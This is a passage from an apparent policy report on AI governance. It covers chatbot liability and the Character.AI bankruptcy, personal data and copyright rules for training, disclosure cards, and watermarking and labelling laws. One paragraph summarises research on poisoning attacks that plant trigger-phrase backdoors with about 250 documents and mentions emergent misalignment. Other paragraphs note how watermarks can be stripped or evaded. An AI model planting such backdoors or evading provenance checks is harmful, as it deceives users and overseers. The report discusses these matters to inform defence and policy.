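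The framework cites two European proposals as examples of updated law, but only one survived. The European Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI and have to prove fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and it formally did so in October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed criticism of EU regulation by the US vice president, JD Vance, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. A European Parliament committee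 had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

The revised Product Liability Directive has become law. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Manufacturers are liable under it for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It also covers AI and other software, as well as psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025).

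If the clinic were in the EU and the vendor had launched the chatbot after that date, the patient could sue the vendor as the manufacturer. She would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to connect a defect in the chatbot to her injury. The directive makes this easier by letting a judge order the vendor to disclose evidence and, in some situations, presume the defect, the causal link or both. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* lists these situations. One is when technical complexity makes proof unduly difficult and the patient has shown that a defect or causal link is likely. Another is when the vendor refuses to disclose what the judge ordered. These rules are current law's strongest answer to the objection that nobody can separate the causes of an AI error.

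The patient's position against the clinic is weaker. Her complaint would be that the clinic chose or supervised the chatbot badly, which is a claim about fault. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves such claims to national law, and the withdrawn directive was meant to make them easier to prove. So in the EU, suing the company that made a chatbot may become simpler than suing the organisation that offered it to patients. Timing could also cause differences between countries. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft bills.

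No-fault insurance would avoid most of these arguments. An insurer would pay the patient's costs without asking who was to blame, as happens with some motor accident claims in the United States. The AI Verify Foundation says only that the idea deserves further study, and several problems need solving first. If every vendor paid the same premium, careful vendors would subsidize careless ones. To charge according to risk, insurers would need reliable figures on how often chatbots cause harm, and those depend on incident reporting. Someone would also have to decide who pays premiums for a model that anyone can download free.

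The clinic's existing insurance may not cover the gap, because its insurer could argue that a chatbot's reply is not medical care while the vendor's insurer argues that it is. Before launch, a clinic should ask both insurers to state in writing whether they would cover such a claim. Otherwise, a patient who wins in court may find that no one can pay.

### When the deployer cannot pay

A lawsuit against Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots based on celebrities and fictional characters or design their own, has put this problem before a court. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had both worked on AI at Google, launched the service in 2021. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes how Google later hired them back and licensed the company's technology without buying the company. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, alleging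 that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (CNN, 2026) reports that other families accused it of showing children sexual content or encouraging self-harm.

Garcia also sued Google, which tested whether liability can extend to companies earlier in the development chain. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her to argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer", meaning a company that makes part of a defective product. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and supplied infrastructure the app needed to run. In a statement to Law360 for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google denied making the app or any part of it.

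The ruling is weaker evidence than it may appear, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google then agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, so no trial established whether Google was liable. The argument would also be harder to use against the clinic case's developer, which published its weights for everyone and may never have heard of the vendor.

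Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that legal costs from the lawsuits had contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. To save money, it had stopped developing its own models and begun adapting open-weight ones (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*), which put it in much the same position as the clinic's vendor.

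Bankruptcy limits what an injured user can do because American law freezes lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Character.AI asked the court to restate that the freeze applies worldwide. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that the company also argued that its roughly 163 million past and present users are not creditors to whom it must send notice, and planned to inform them through its blog and app. A family that had not yet connected a child's illness with the chatbot could easily miss the case.

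Character.AI's prospective buyer does not intend to take over claims from before the sale. On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as its first bidder for the platform. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the signed contract requires a court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with the service before the sale. Character.AI's promises about privacy and the protection of minors expire when the sale closes, and the buyer makes none of its own in the contract. The company also asked to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer confidential, which would make it hard for people to hold the owner to account.

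There is a reasonable case for shielding a buyer from old claims. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that the company's banker said lawsuits and regulatory trouble had put off bidders, and that an earlier search among 28 potential buyers produced one unusable offer. Without protection, a buyer would pay less or stay away, leaving less money for creditors, including any injured users with valid claims.

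That argument applies to past debts but doesn't justify dropping future safeguards. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia told the court that the platform cannot be transferred without the protections required by state consumer and chatbot laws. They also objected to the sale of private chats, especially children's, as Hong (2026) describes in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

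Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer, which meets one of the states' demands. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

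The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's payment brings the total to about $45 million, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The buyer may take over some of those debts, but the bankruptcy costs must also be paid from the $45 million.

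IMDA's guidelines named Character.AI as an example of a companion chatbot in July 2026, three months before the company filed. A rule that holds the deployer responsible first is of limited use to someone whose deployer has run out of money, and the 2024 framework does not discuss insolvency. Governments could require operators of higher-risk chatbots to carry insurance, as many countries do with drivers, or make upstream companies pay when a deployer cannot. The second option would give developers a reason to check who uses their models, but it would be very hard to apply to open-weight models. Until a government adopts one of these measures, the clinic can best protect its patients by asking its vendor for proof of insurance before signing.

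## The use of data in training

Frameworks' questions about data cover privacy, copyright, quality and tampering. Suppose the developer of the model behind the clinic's chatbot trained it on a web page about warfarin. The page quotes a patient by name, so the developer needed to know whether it could use her personal data. The doctor who wrote the page owns the copyright, so the developer also needed to know whether it could use the text. The advice might be out of date or suit only some patients, which would make the chatbot's answers worse. An attacker might also have edited the page to add false advice.

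A developer can handle one problem with training data well and another badly. It could license every medical textbook it uses and still produce a model that knows little about patients in Southeast Asia, or remove every patient's name from books it had pirated. Laws deal mainly with personal data and copyright, because people outside the company have a right to object to how these are used. The AI Verify Foundation's 2024 framework treats both as contentious and recommends that policymakers take a "pragmatic" approach to them. Ensuring data quality and preventing tampering depend more on the developer's own care, although bad medical data could easily do more harm than an unlicensed page.

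### Memorisation

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting its weights after each mistake. This mostly teaches it general patterns, such as how a sentence about dosage tends to end. But if the same passage appears many times in the training data, the model can learn to predict it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of which had appeared in only one document. The recovered text included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

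Memorisation connects privacy with copyright because a model can store a phone number and a song verse in the same way. Reproducing the number discloses personal data, and reproducing the verse copies a work. Developers can make both less likely by removing duplicate pages before training, or they can filter both from the output. However, the memorised text remains in the weights after filtering, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

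In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's safeguards kept its model from generating more than 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from the claimants' books. This contributed to Meta's victory, according to Singapore's Ministry of Law, in *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026).

Judges disagree about whether a model is itself a copy of what it has memorised. In November 2025 the English High Court ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German song lyrics, which users could retrieve with simple prompts. The two courts applied different laws to different models, so both could be right. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a vendor that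 downloads an open-weight model may also be copying any works the model has memorised.

### Singapore's guidelines on personal data

Developers struggle to remove information from a trained model, so it matters whether people hear about the training beforehand. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) gives this as a reason for its new notices about AI training, Lee (2026) reports in *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models*. The PDPC worries that a model could expose health, credit or children's records, or allow someone to reconstruct them. It issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI on 20 July 2026, after 40 organisations commented on the draft, according to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity*.

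The guidelines interpret Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, which requires organisations to get consent before collecting or using personal data, unless the law allows otherwise. The Act designates IMDA as the PDPC, so the agency that writes Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks also enforces this law. The Act's main data protection duties do not apply to public agencies.

One exception to consent covers "publicly available" data, which the Act defines mainly as data generally available to the public. Under the guidelines, this exception lets a developer scrape personal data from any web page open to everyone. The developer's purpose must still be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

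Logins, paywalls and tools that block bots make it harder to decide whether data is public. The PDPC calls them digital barriers and says that a barrier does not by itself stop data from being public. Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) lists four factors for developers to consider: what the barrier is for, whom it keeps out, how many steps it takes to get past, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. Drew Network Asia's *PDPC update* (2026) gives examples from the June draft of data that the PDPC would still treat as public, including an official register that charges a fee, a news site that offers a few free articles a month, and a large forum that anyone can join by registering. By this reasoning, a support group that admits only people with a particular illness would probably not be public.

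In doubtful cases, a developer that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning and show it to the PDPC on request. The software industry group BSA objected to the guidelines because whoever controls access to data could in effect decide alone whether it was public. The written record has the opposite weakness because it leaves the first judgment to the developer, and the people whose data is at stake will probably never see the record. The PDPC advises people to put up a suitable barrier if they do not want companies to scrape their data, but an ordinary paywall or sign-up page may not be enough.

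A company that wants to train a model on its own customers' data usually needs their consent. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that a general notice about "new product development" is no longer enough for large-scale training, and that the notice must expressly mention AI. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival*, gave the example of a customer service team that wants to train a model on recorded calls. The team could update its privacy policy and the script that staff use to ask for consent. Consent given years ago may not cover this training, because a company needs fresh consent if training departs materially from the original purpose, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026).

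As Baker McKenzie points out, a company has to give these notices only if it relies on consent, so Lee's description of them as mandatory is too broad. The Act has exceptions for research and for improving a business, and a company that properly uses data under an exception has no general duty to notify. A bank that qualified for the business improvement exception could therefore train a model on customers' records without telling them.

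The table separates what the Act requires from what the PDPC adds.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Get consent unless the law allows otherwise | Binding under the Act |
| Use data only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate | Binding under the Act |
| Do not make customers accept AI training as a condition of service, beyond what the service reasonably needs | Binding under the Act |
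| Mention AI when asking for consent to large-scale training | PDPC's interpretation of a binding duty |
| Keep a written record in doubtful cases of "public" data | PDPC's condition for relying on the exception |
| Describe the types of data and how to withdraw; anonymise where possible | Encouraged |

The guidelines are advisory, but they interpret binding duties under the Act, as Baker McKenzie notes. Rajah & Tann Asia expects them to play a key role in deciding whether a company has broken the Act, so a company that departs from them should be ready to defend its own reading of the law.

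People can also ask to see or correct their data after training. The PDPC expects companies to agree where reasonable, remove inaccurate data before the next training run and consider output filters in the meantime. This is a sensible response to the technical limits, but a person whose details a model has memorised may have to wait until the next version for a correction.

### Copyright rules in four places

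Copyright law gives developers and authors very different starting positions depending on where the copying happens.

| Place | Can a company train on public works without a licence? | How can an author refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access | By controlling access |
| EU | Yes, unless the author has opted out | With a machine-readable notice |
| US | Sometimes, if the use is "fair" | By suing and defeating that defence |
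| UK | Generally not, for commercial training in the UK | By withholding a licence |

Singapore's copyright exception dates from 2021 and covers "computational data analysis", which includes machine learning. Reed Smith lists its conditions, which include having lawful access to the work, using the copy only for the analysis, and not sharing it except to verify results or for joint research. Singapore's Ministry of Law says the exception covers generative AI and commercial training. The exception does not cover a chatbot's output, so output that reproduces a protected story can still infringe copyright.

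Authors in Singapore cannot opt out by contract, because the law voids any term that excludes or restricts the exception. They also cannot rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid, because it has no legal force. They can put up a paywall, and a developer that gets around one loses the exception. Baker McKenzie's note *Singapore* reports that the government rejected proposals from technology companies to let developers bypass such controls.

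A contract term that bans AI training is void, but a developer that breaches a database's other terms of use may lose its lawful access and therefore the exception. It is unclear whether a term such as "personal use only" counts as a ban on training or as one of these other terms. The ministry asked about this in a consultation that closed on 22 October 2026.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. According to Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), there is no agreed standard for doing this, and developers do not always respect existing opt-out tools. The organisation, which publishes free copyright licences, proposes a standard and an EU register of opt-outs.

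The EU's top court is considering its first case on generative AI, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. In November 2026, Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the court, addressed training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, although he considered the questions about it hypothetical. His partly provisional analysis treats training as involving copying and suggests that the EU exception covers it. He was stricter about answers based on articles that a chatbot fetches live. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that these answers can breach publishers' rights if they let readers skip the article or if the system scraped past a paywall, though facts remain free for anyone to use.

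American copyright law has no special exception for AI training, so courts ask whether a use is fair, considering its purpose, the kind of work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco reached similar results for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had shown too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that unlicensed training would often be illegal, because models could flood the market with competing works.

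Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Neither ruling binds other courts. A third judge had already rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, but that case concerned a legal search tool that competed with the claimant's product and did not generate text. A large settlement over piracy also provides little guidance on training with books that a company bought.

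British copyright law has a text-mining exception only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government favoured a commercial exception that would let rights holders opt out, but ministers backed away after artists protested. Developers can easily avoid the law by training their models outside the UK. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It dropped another claim, about output, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

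### A novelist's website

A hypothetical novelist in Singapore has a small public website. One page contains a short story, and another describes her treatment for depression and mentions her daughter's school. A developer scrapes both pages to train a model.

The developer may copy the story under Singapore's copyright exception, even if the novelist has written "no AI training" at the top of the page. It may also use the personal details without her consent, but only if a reasonable person would consider the purpose appropriate. This condition gives her some protection, because the developer can train a model to write English without using details of her daughter's school. The daughter may never have agreed to appear on the website.

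A paywall would affect the two pages differently. If the developer got around it, the copyright exception would no longer cover the story. But the personal page might still count as publicly available, since anyone could pay to read it. She could protect that page better by showing it only to people she approves. She cannot easily do this with the story, because a little-known writer needs strangers to find her work. In the EU she could leave the story open and opt out, although she would depend on developers recognising her notice.

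Rights holders argue that if AI developers can use an author's story without her permission, they have no reason to pay for a licence, and their models may produce fiction that competes with hers. Stephens, in *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, criticises Singapore for stopping authors from using contracts to prevent unlicensed commercial use. The information industry group SIIA (2024) raised a similar concern about licences that its members sell to AI developers. Its members also invest heavily in AI, so this is not simply a dispute between artists and technology companies.

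Developers reply that they cannot negotiate a licence for every web page. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief with funding from Meta, adds that countries with strict rules may miss out on models that understand their languages and cultures. It also points out that copyright still applies to a model's output. This would help the novelist if the model reproduced her story, but not if it wrote a thousand new stories in her style, because copyright does not protect style.

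The rights holders have the stronger argument on that point, but payment may not solve her problem either. One short story is a tiny part of a training dataset, so a licence would probably earn her very little, and being able to refuse may matter more to her than the fee.

Biga is right that "balance" is misleading here, because easier access for developers means less for data owners. Calling for pragmatism does not settle which side should give way. Singapore has already decided largely in favour of developers where pages are open, and stating this would make its framework clearer. A more useful approach would treat the novelist's two pages differently. Developers should remove details about her health and her daughter by default, since this would have almost no effect on the model. She should have a standard, legally binding way to opt her story out. Even Biga wants standardised, machine-readable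 reservations. Singapore's Ministry of Law prefers to keep technical signals voluntary because technology changes faster than legislation, but a law could require developers to respect a recognised signal without specifying its format.

### Disclosure of training data

The novelist may also never learn that a developer used her website. Like Company had the same problem, despite having far more resources. The EU court's adviser recommended rejecting its questions about training partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

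The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The official template asks for the main public datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The list would therefore probably include a national newspaper's site but leave out a novelist's site with only a few pages.

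California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop their generative AI. They must state, for example, whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information and whether they bought or licensed it. Most large models are trained on both copyrighted works and personal information. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force companies to reveal trade secrets.

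More detail about training data would help rights holders, but a full list of web addresses could also help competitors and attackers find the same sources. A search tool might be a better compromise. A novelist could enter her own domain and learn whether the developer had used it, without seeing the rest of the list.

### Quality, representativeness and tampering

Legal training data can still produce a poor model. The 2024 framework recommends labelling data accurately and consistently and using software to clean it. Developers also need data that represents the people who will use the model. In a January 2026 safety test that Teo describes, some teams found that a chatbot answered a harmful request in Khmer after refusing it in English. One likely reason is that developers had less Khmer material for training the safeguards.

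The framework proposes that governments work with local communities to build reference datasets, which are trusted collections that developers can use to train or test models. A health ministry could publish doctors' answers, in Malay and Tamil, to common questions about medicines. It would have to keep some of the questions secret, because a model trained on all of them could score well by memorising the answers.

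Protecting privacy and copyright can lower the quality of training data. If reputable publishers opt out and spam websites do not, the remaining data gets worse. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) promotes synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, as a way to train models without personal information. But synthetic hospital records may contain too few examples of a rare drug reaction, which it is most important for a clinic's chatbot to recognise.

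Tampering is harder to detect than poor quality because the attacker wants the data to look normal. In a poisoning attack, someone plants material in the training data that teaches a model to misbehave, often only when its input contains a particular phrase. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment does not show that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

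Developers can make poisoning harder by recording where each document came from and when they collected it. The PDPC recommends such records for privacy, since they also help a company find one person's data. Data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). A vendor that adapts somebody else's model usually cannot inspect the original data, so it has to look for the effects in the finished chatbot.

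## Disclosure to users and labelling of AI-generated content

The clinic's patient can inspect even less than the vendor can, so she depends on the clinic to tell her what its chatbot can do and where it goes wrong. If she later finds an article about warfarin online, she may want to know whether an AI wrote it, which is information about a piece of content rather than a system. A company can describe a system in a document, but a mark on an article or picture has to stay with it, often across websites and apps that its creator does not control.

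### From model cards to the chatbot info card

Many developers publish a model card, a short document about what a model does, how they tested it and where it falls short. In 2023 the AI Verify Foundation and its co-authors said these disclosures were sometimes incomplete. They proposed "nutrition labels" that would cover a model's abilities, limits, test results, training datasets, built-in safeguards, and intended and restricted uses.

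The AI Verify Foundation expanded the list to seven items in its 2024 framework:

1. The types of training data and how the developer processed them.
2. The computing infrastructure used for training, with its environmental impact where possible.
3. The tests the developer ran and their main results.
4. Safety measures, such as techniques to correct bias.
5. Known risks and limitations.
6. The intended use.
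7. How the developer uses and protects users' data.

The 2023 list did not include infrastructure or user data. Standard headings would let a vendor compare two models before choosing one. The comparison with food labels is misleading in one respect, because shoppers can read a food label, but a patient could not tell from a benchmark score whether to believe a chatbot about ibuprofen.

IMDA's chatbot guidelines, which it published on 20 July 2026, are for people like her. They cover the finished application instead of the model, and IMDA compares the new chatbot info card to a "medical label". After interviewing local chatbot users, it settled on four questions that each card should answer:

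1. What can the chatbot do, and what is it unsuitable for?
2. How reliable and safe is it?
3. What happens to users' data?
4. How can users report a problem, and what response should they expect?

The minimum is one "substantive disclosure" under each question. IMDA defines this as a concrete, specific statement that users can act on. Deployers decide what else to include.

IMDA also wants deployers to show users a short safety statement, with a link to the card, before their first conversation starts. After that, users should be able to open the card from inside the chatbot, for example through an information icon. The language should suit a general adult audience, at roughly secondary-school level, with a summary first and the details a click away.

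Deployers should publish the card by the time outsiders can use the chatbot, even in a trial version, so that a parent can read it before a child starts chatting. They should update it within a reasonable time after any change that meaningfully affects users. The clinic would need to revise its card if its vendor switched to a model that handled medical questions differently, or if patients began using the chatbot widely for something risky that nobody had planned for. A routine security patch would not require an update. IMDA suggests reviewing the card yearly in any case and dating each version.

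The voluntary guidelines exclude chatbots that only a company's own staff use. Google, the banks DBS and OCBC, and Singapore Airlines have indicated that they will "reference" the guidelines, according to MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). That is a looser promise than following them. IMDA says Singapore's financial regulator and health ministry also support the guidelines, according to Baker McKenzie. Their support could matter more because IMDA expects such regulators to develop more specific rules for their own sectors.

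### Rewriting an empty safety statement

Suppose the clinic's draft card answers the question about safety like this:

> We take safety seriously and have robust safeguards in place.

IMDA gives both halves of that sentence as examples of what to avoid. A patient who reads it learns nothing about the chatbot's weaknesses and has no reason to behave differently. A better version would be:

> This chatbot answers general questions about common medicines. It can miss dangerous combinations, even when its answers sound certain. If you already take a medicine, ask a pharmacist before adding another, including painkillers sold without a prescription. In June our pharmacist tested it on 100 dangerous combinations, and it missed four.

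The test result is invented, and a real clinic would have to run the test. IMDA does not ask for numbers, so the clinic could describe how it tested the chatbot instead of giving a result. To answer the other questions, the clinic could say that the chatbot cannot diagnose illness, that it deletes conversations after 30 days, and that a nurse answers reports within two working days.

The minimum is much easier to meet than this. IMDA's example of an acceptable disclosure is that a chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its responses before important decisions. Almost any deployer could copy that sentence, but it would not help a patient choose between two chatbots and would not have warned the woman on warfarin about painkillers. The standard therefore excludes slogans but allows boilerplate, which IMDA could fix by asking each deployer to disclose at least one risk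 specific to its chatbot.

### How much developers disclose

Under the guidelines, deployers need to pass on only what is reasonably available to them, so a good card depends partly on what the model's developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much developers make public, using 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

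Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and it fell in 2025 partly because the researchers made the test harder by replacing some indicators and raising the bar for others. Companies also cooperated less. Of the nine that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, all wrote their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025.

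Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. Training data and compute are the first two items on Singapore's "food label" for AI models. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a vendor cannot tell whether a model did well on a medical test because it had memorised the answers.

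Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. A vendor can download their models without learning much about how the companies made them.

The index rewards disclosure and does not measure safety, so a company can earn a point by publishing a bad test result. It also dates quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models in this edition, and both companies have since released several newer ones.

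### How watermarks and signed records work

A watermark is a hidden pattern within the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024:

1. The model works out which words could come next. After "The weather today was cold and", both "grey" and "overcast" would do.
2. Without a watermark, a random number settles the choice.
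3. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it. The choice still looks random to a reader.
4. Somebody with the key can later check whether the words in a text fit the key's choices more often than chance would explain.

A watermark of this kind is easier to detect in longer texts. In a simplified version, suppose the key assigns "heads" or "tails" to every candidate word, and the model always picks from two candidates, preferring heads. At least one of the two will be heads three times out of four, so about 75% of the model's words will be heads, compared with 50% in a person's writing. In a 20-word text, that means about 15 heads instead of 10, and a person would reach 15 by luck about once in 50 texts. In a 200-word text, it means about 150 instead of 100, and a person would practically never reach 150 by luck.

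Watermarking text also requires the model to have more than one suitable word to choose from, so that the key can influence which one it picks. Only one word can correctly follow *Principia* in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, so the key cannot affect the choice. A short, factual reply about a dose of medicine would therefore carry a very weak watermark, if any, although a patient might most want to check the origin of this kind of text.

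A signed provenance record is a note attached to a file that says where the file came from. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe and Microsoft. Under this standard, an AI tool that creates a picture attaches a record of its origin and a digital signature made with a secret key. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry. Anyone with a C2PA reader can then see the history, and the signature will no longer match if someone tampers with the signed material. Camera makers also use the standard, so a genuine photograph can carry evidence of its origin too.

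### How marks fail

The record is easy to lose because it is stored in the file's metadata, separately from the picture. A screenshot or file conversion can remove it, and some platforms strip it on upload. A text watermark survives copying and some editing, but a complete rewrite destroys it.

Using both signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks helps, since one may survive when the other does not. The EU's code on marking AI content, published in June 2026, includes a commitment to both, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Companies that sign the code must also forbid their users from deliberately removing metadata, as the news-media standards body IPTC explains. This rule is unlikely to stop fraudsters, though it may restrain users such as advertising agencies.

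One company's detector usually cannot read another's watermark. The 2024 framework attributed this to a lack of common standards, and the problem remains for text because each company has its own key. A fact-checker with an anonymous article might have to try a separate detector for every major model. C2PA records avoid this problem because any compatible tool can check them.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a free file checker that anyone can use and a text detector restricted to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and some businesses. One reasonable argument for the restriction is that a forger with unlimited access could keep rewriting a text until the detector found nothing, but it also prevents people such as a clinic's patient from using the detector.

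Content without a mark may still be AI-generated. The text may be too short to show a watermark, a person may have rewritten it, or it may come from a model that doesn't add one. People who run open-weight models control the software that selects the words, so they can often switch a watermark off. Marking could also make unmarked fakes look more genuine if people learn to expect marks on AI-generated pictures. The AI Verify Foundation warned in 2024 that malicious actors might exploit these tools to create "a false sense of authenticity".

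A watermark can also mislead when it is present. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI signature even if they used Claude only to tidy or translate them. Anthropic responds that light proofreading changes too few words to leave a reliable watermark. A translation carries one because Claude chooses every word. If the Singapore novelist had Claude translate her short story, a detector could link the translation to AI even though she invented every scene.

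### Labelling laws

The EU's AI Act now requires both marks for machines and labels for people. Its transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Who can notice the result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Users |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form | Software |
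| Deployer | Label deepfakes | Viewers and listeners |
| Deployer | Label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Readers |

Providers of systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to judge how well they have complied.

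The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives providers and deployers a recognised way to show that they comply. According to Anthropic, a signatory, the code had around 190 signatories by August. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories that provide AI systems commit to offering a way to detect their marks and to making their tools work with other companies' systems. If they succeed, fact-checking would become much easier. For deployers, the code includes an optional EU icon to use as a label.

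The duty to label AI-generated text does not apply when a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. An EU clinic that used AI to write a public leaflet about blood thinners would probably have to label it, unless a doctor had checked it and the clinic accepted editorial responsibility. This exception is sensible because a doctor's review helps readers more than a label would. If the clinic also ran a chatbot, its private replies would not need this label because the clinic does not publish them, but patients would still have to be told that they were talking to AI.

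Barnes & Thornburg also reports that new AI transparency rules took effect in California in the same week as the EU's. China acted earlier, and by 2024 the AI Verify Foundation was citing Chinese regulations that required watermarks on AI-generated content.

Laws that apply only to AI providers and deployers leave a gap, because most people see content through social media, browsers and news sites. A platform that removes metadata or does not display it can defeat a provider's labelling. In 2023 the AI Verify Foundation and its co-authors wanted platforms to label AI content themselves and act quickly when it was harmful. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge says AI providers will have to work with platforms to make marks visible.

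Labels do nothing about harms that do not depend on deception. A woman whose face appears in a faked sexual video is humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake. The EU has dealt with this separately by banning "nudifier" apps from December 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

### Does disclosure help people decide?

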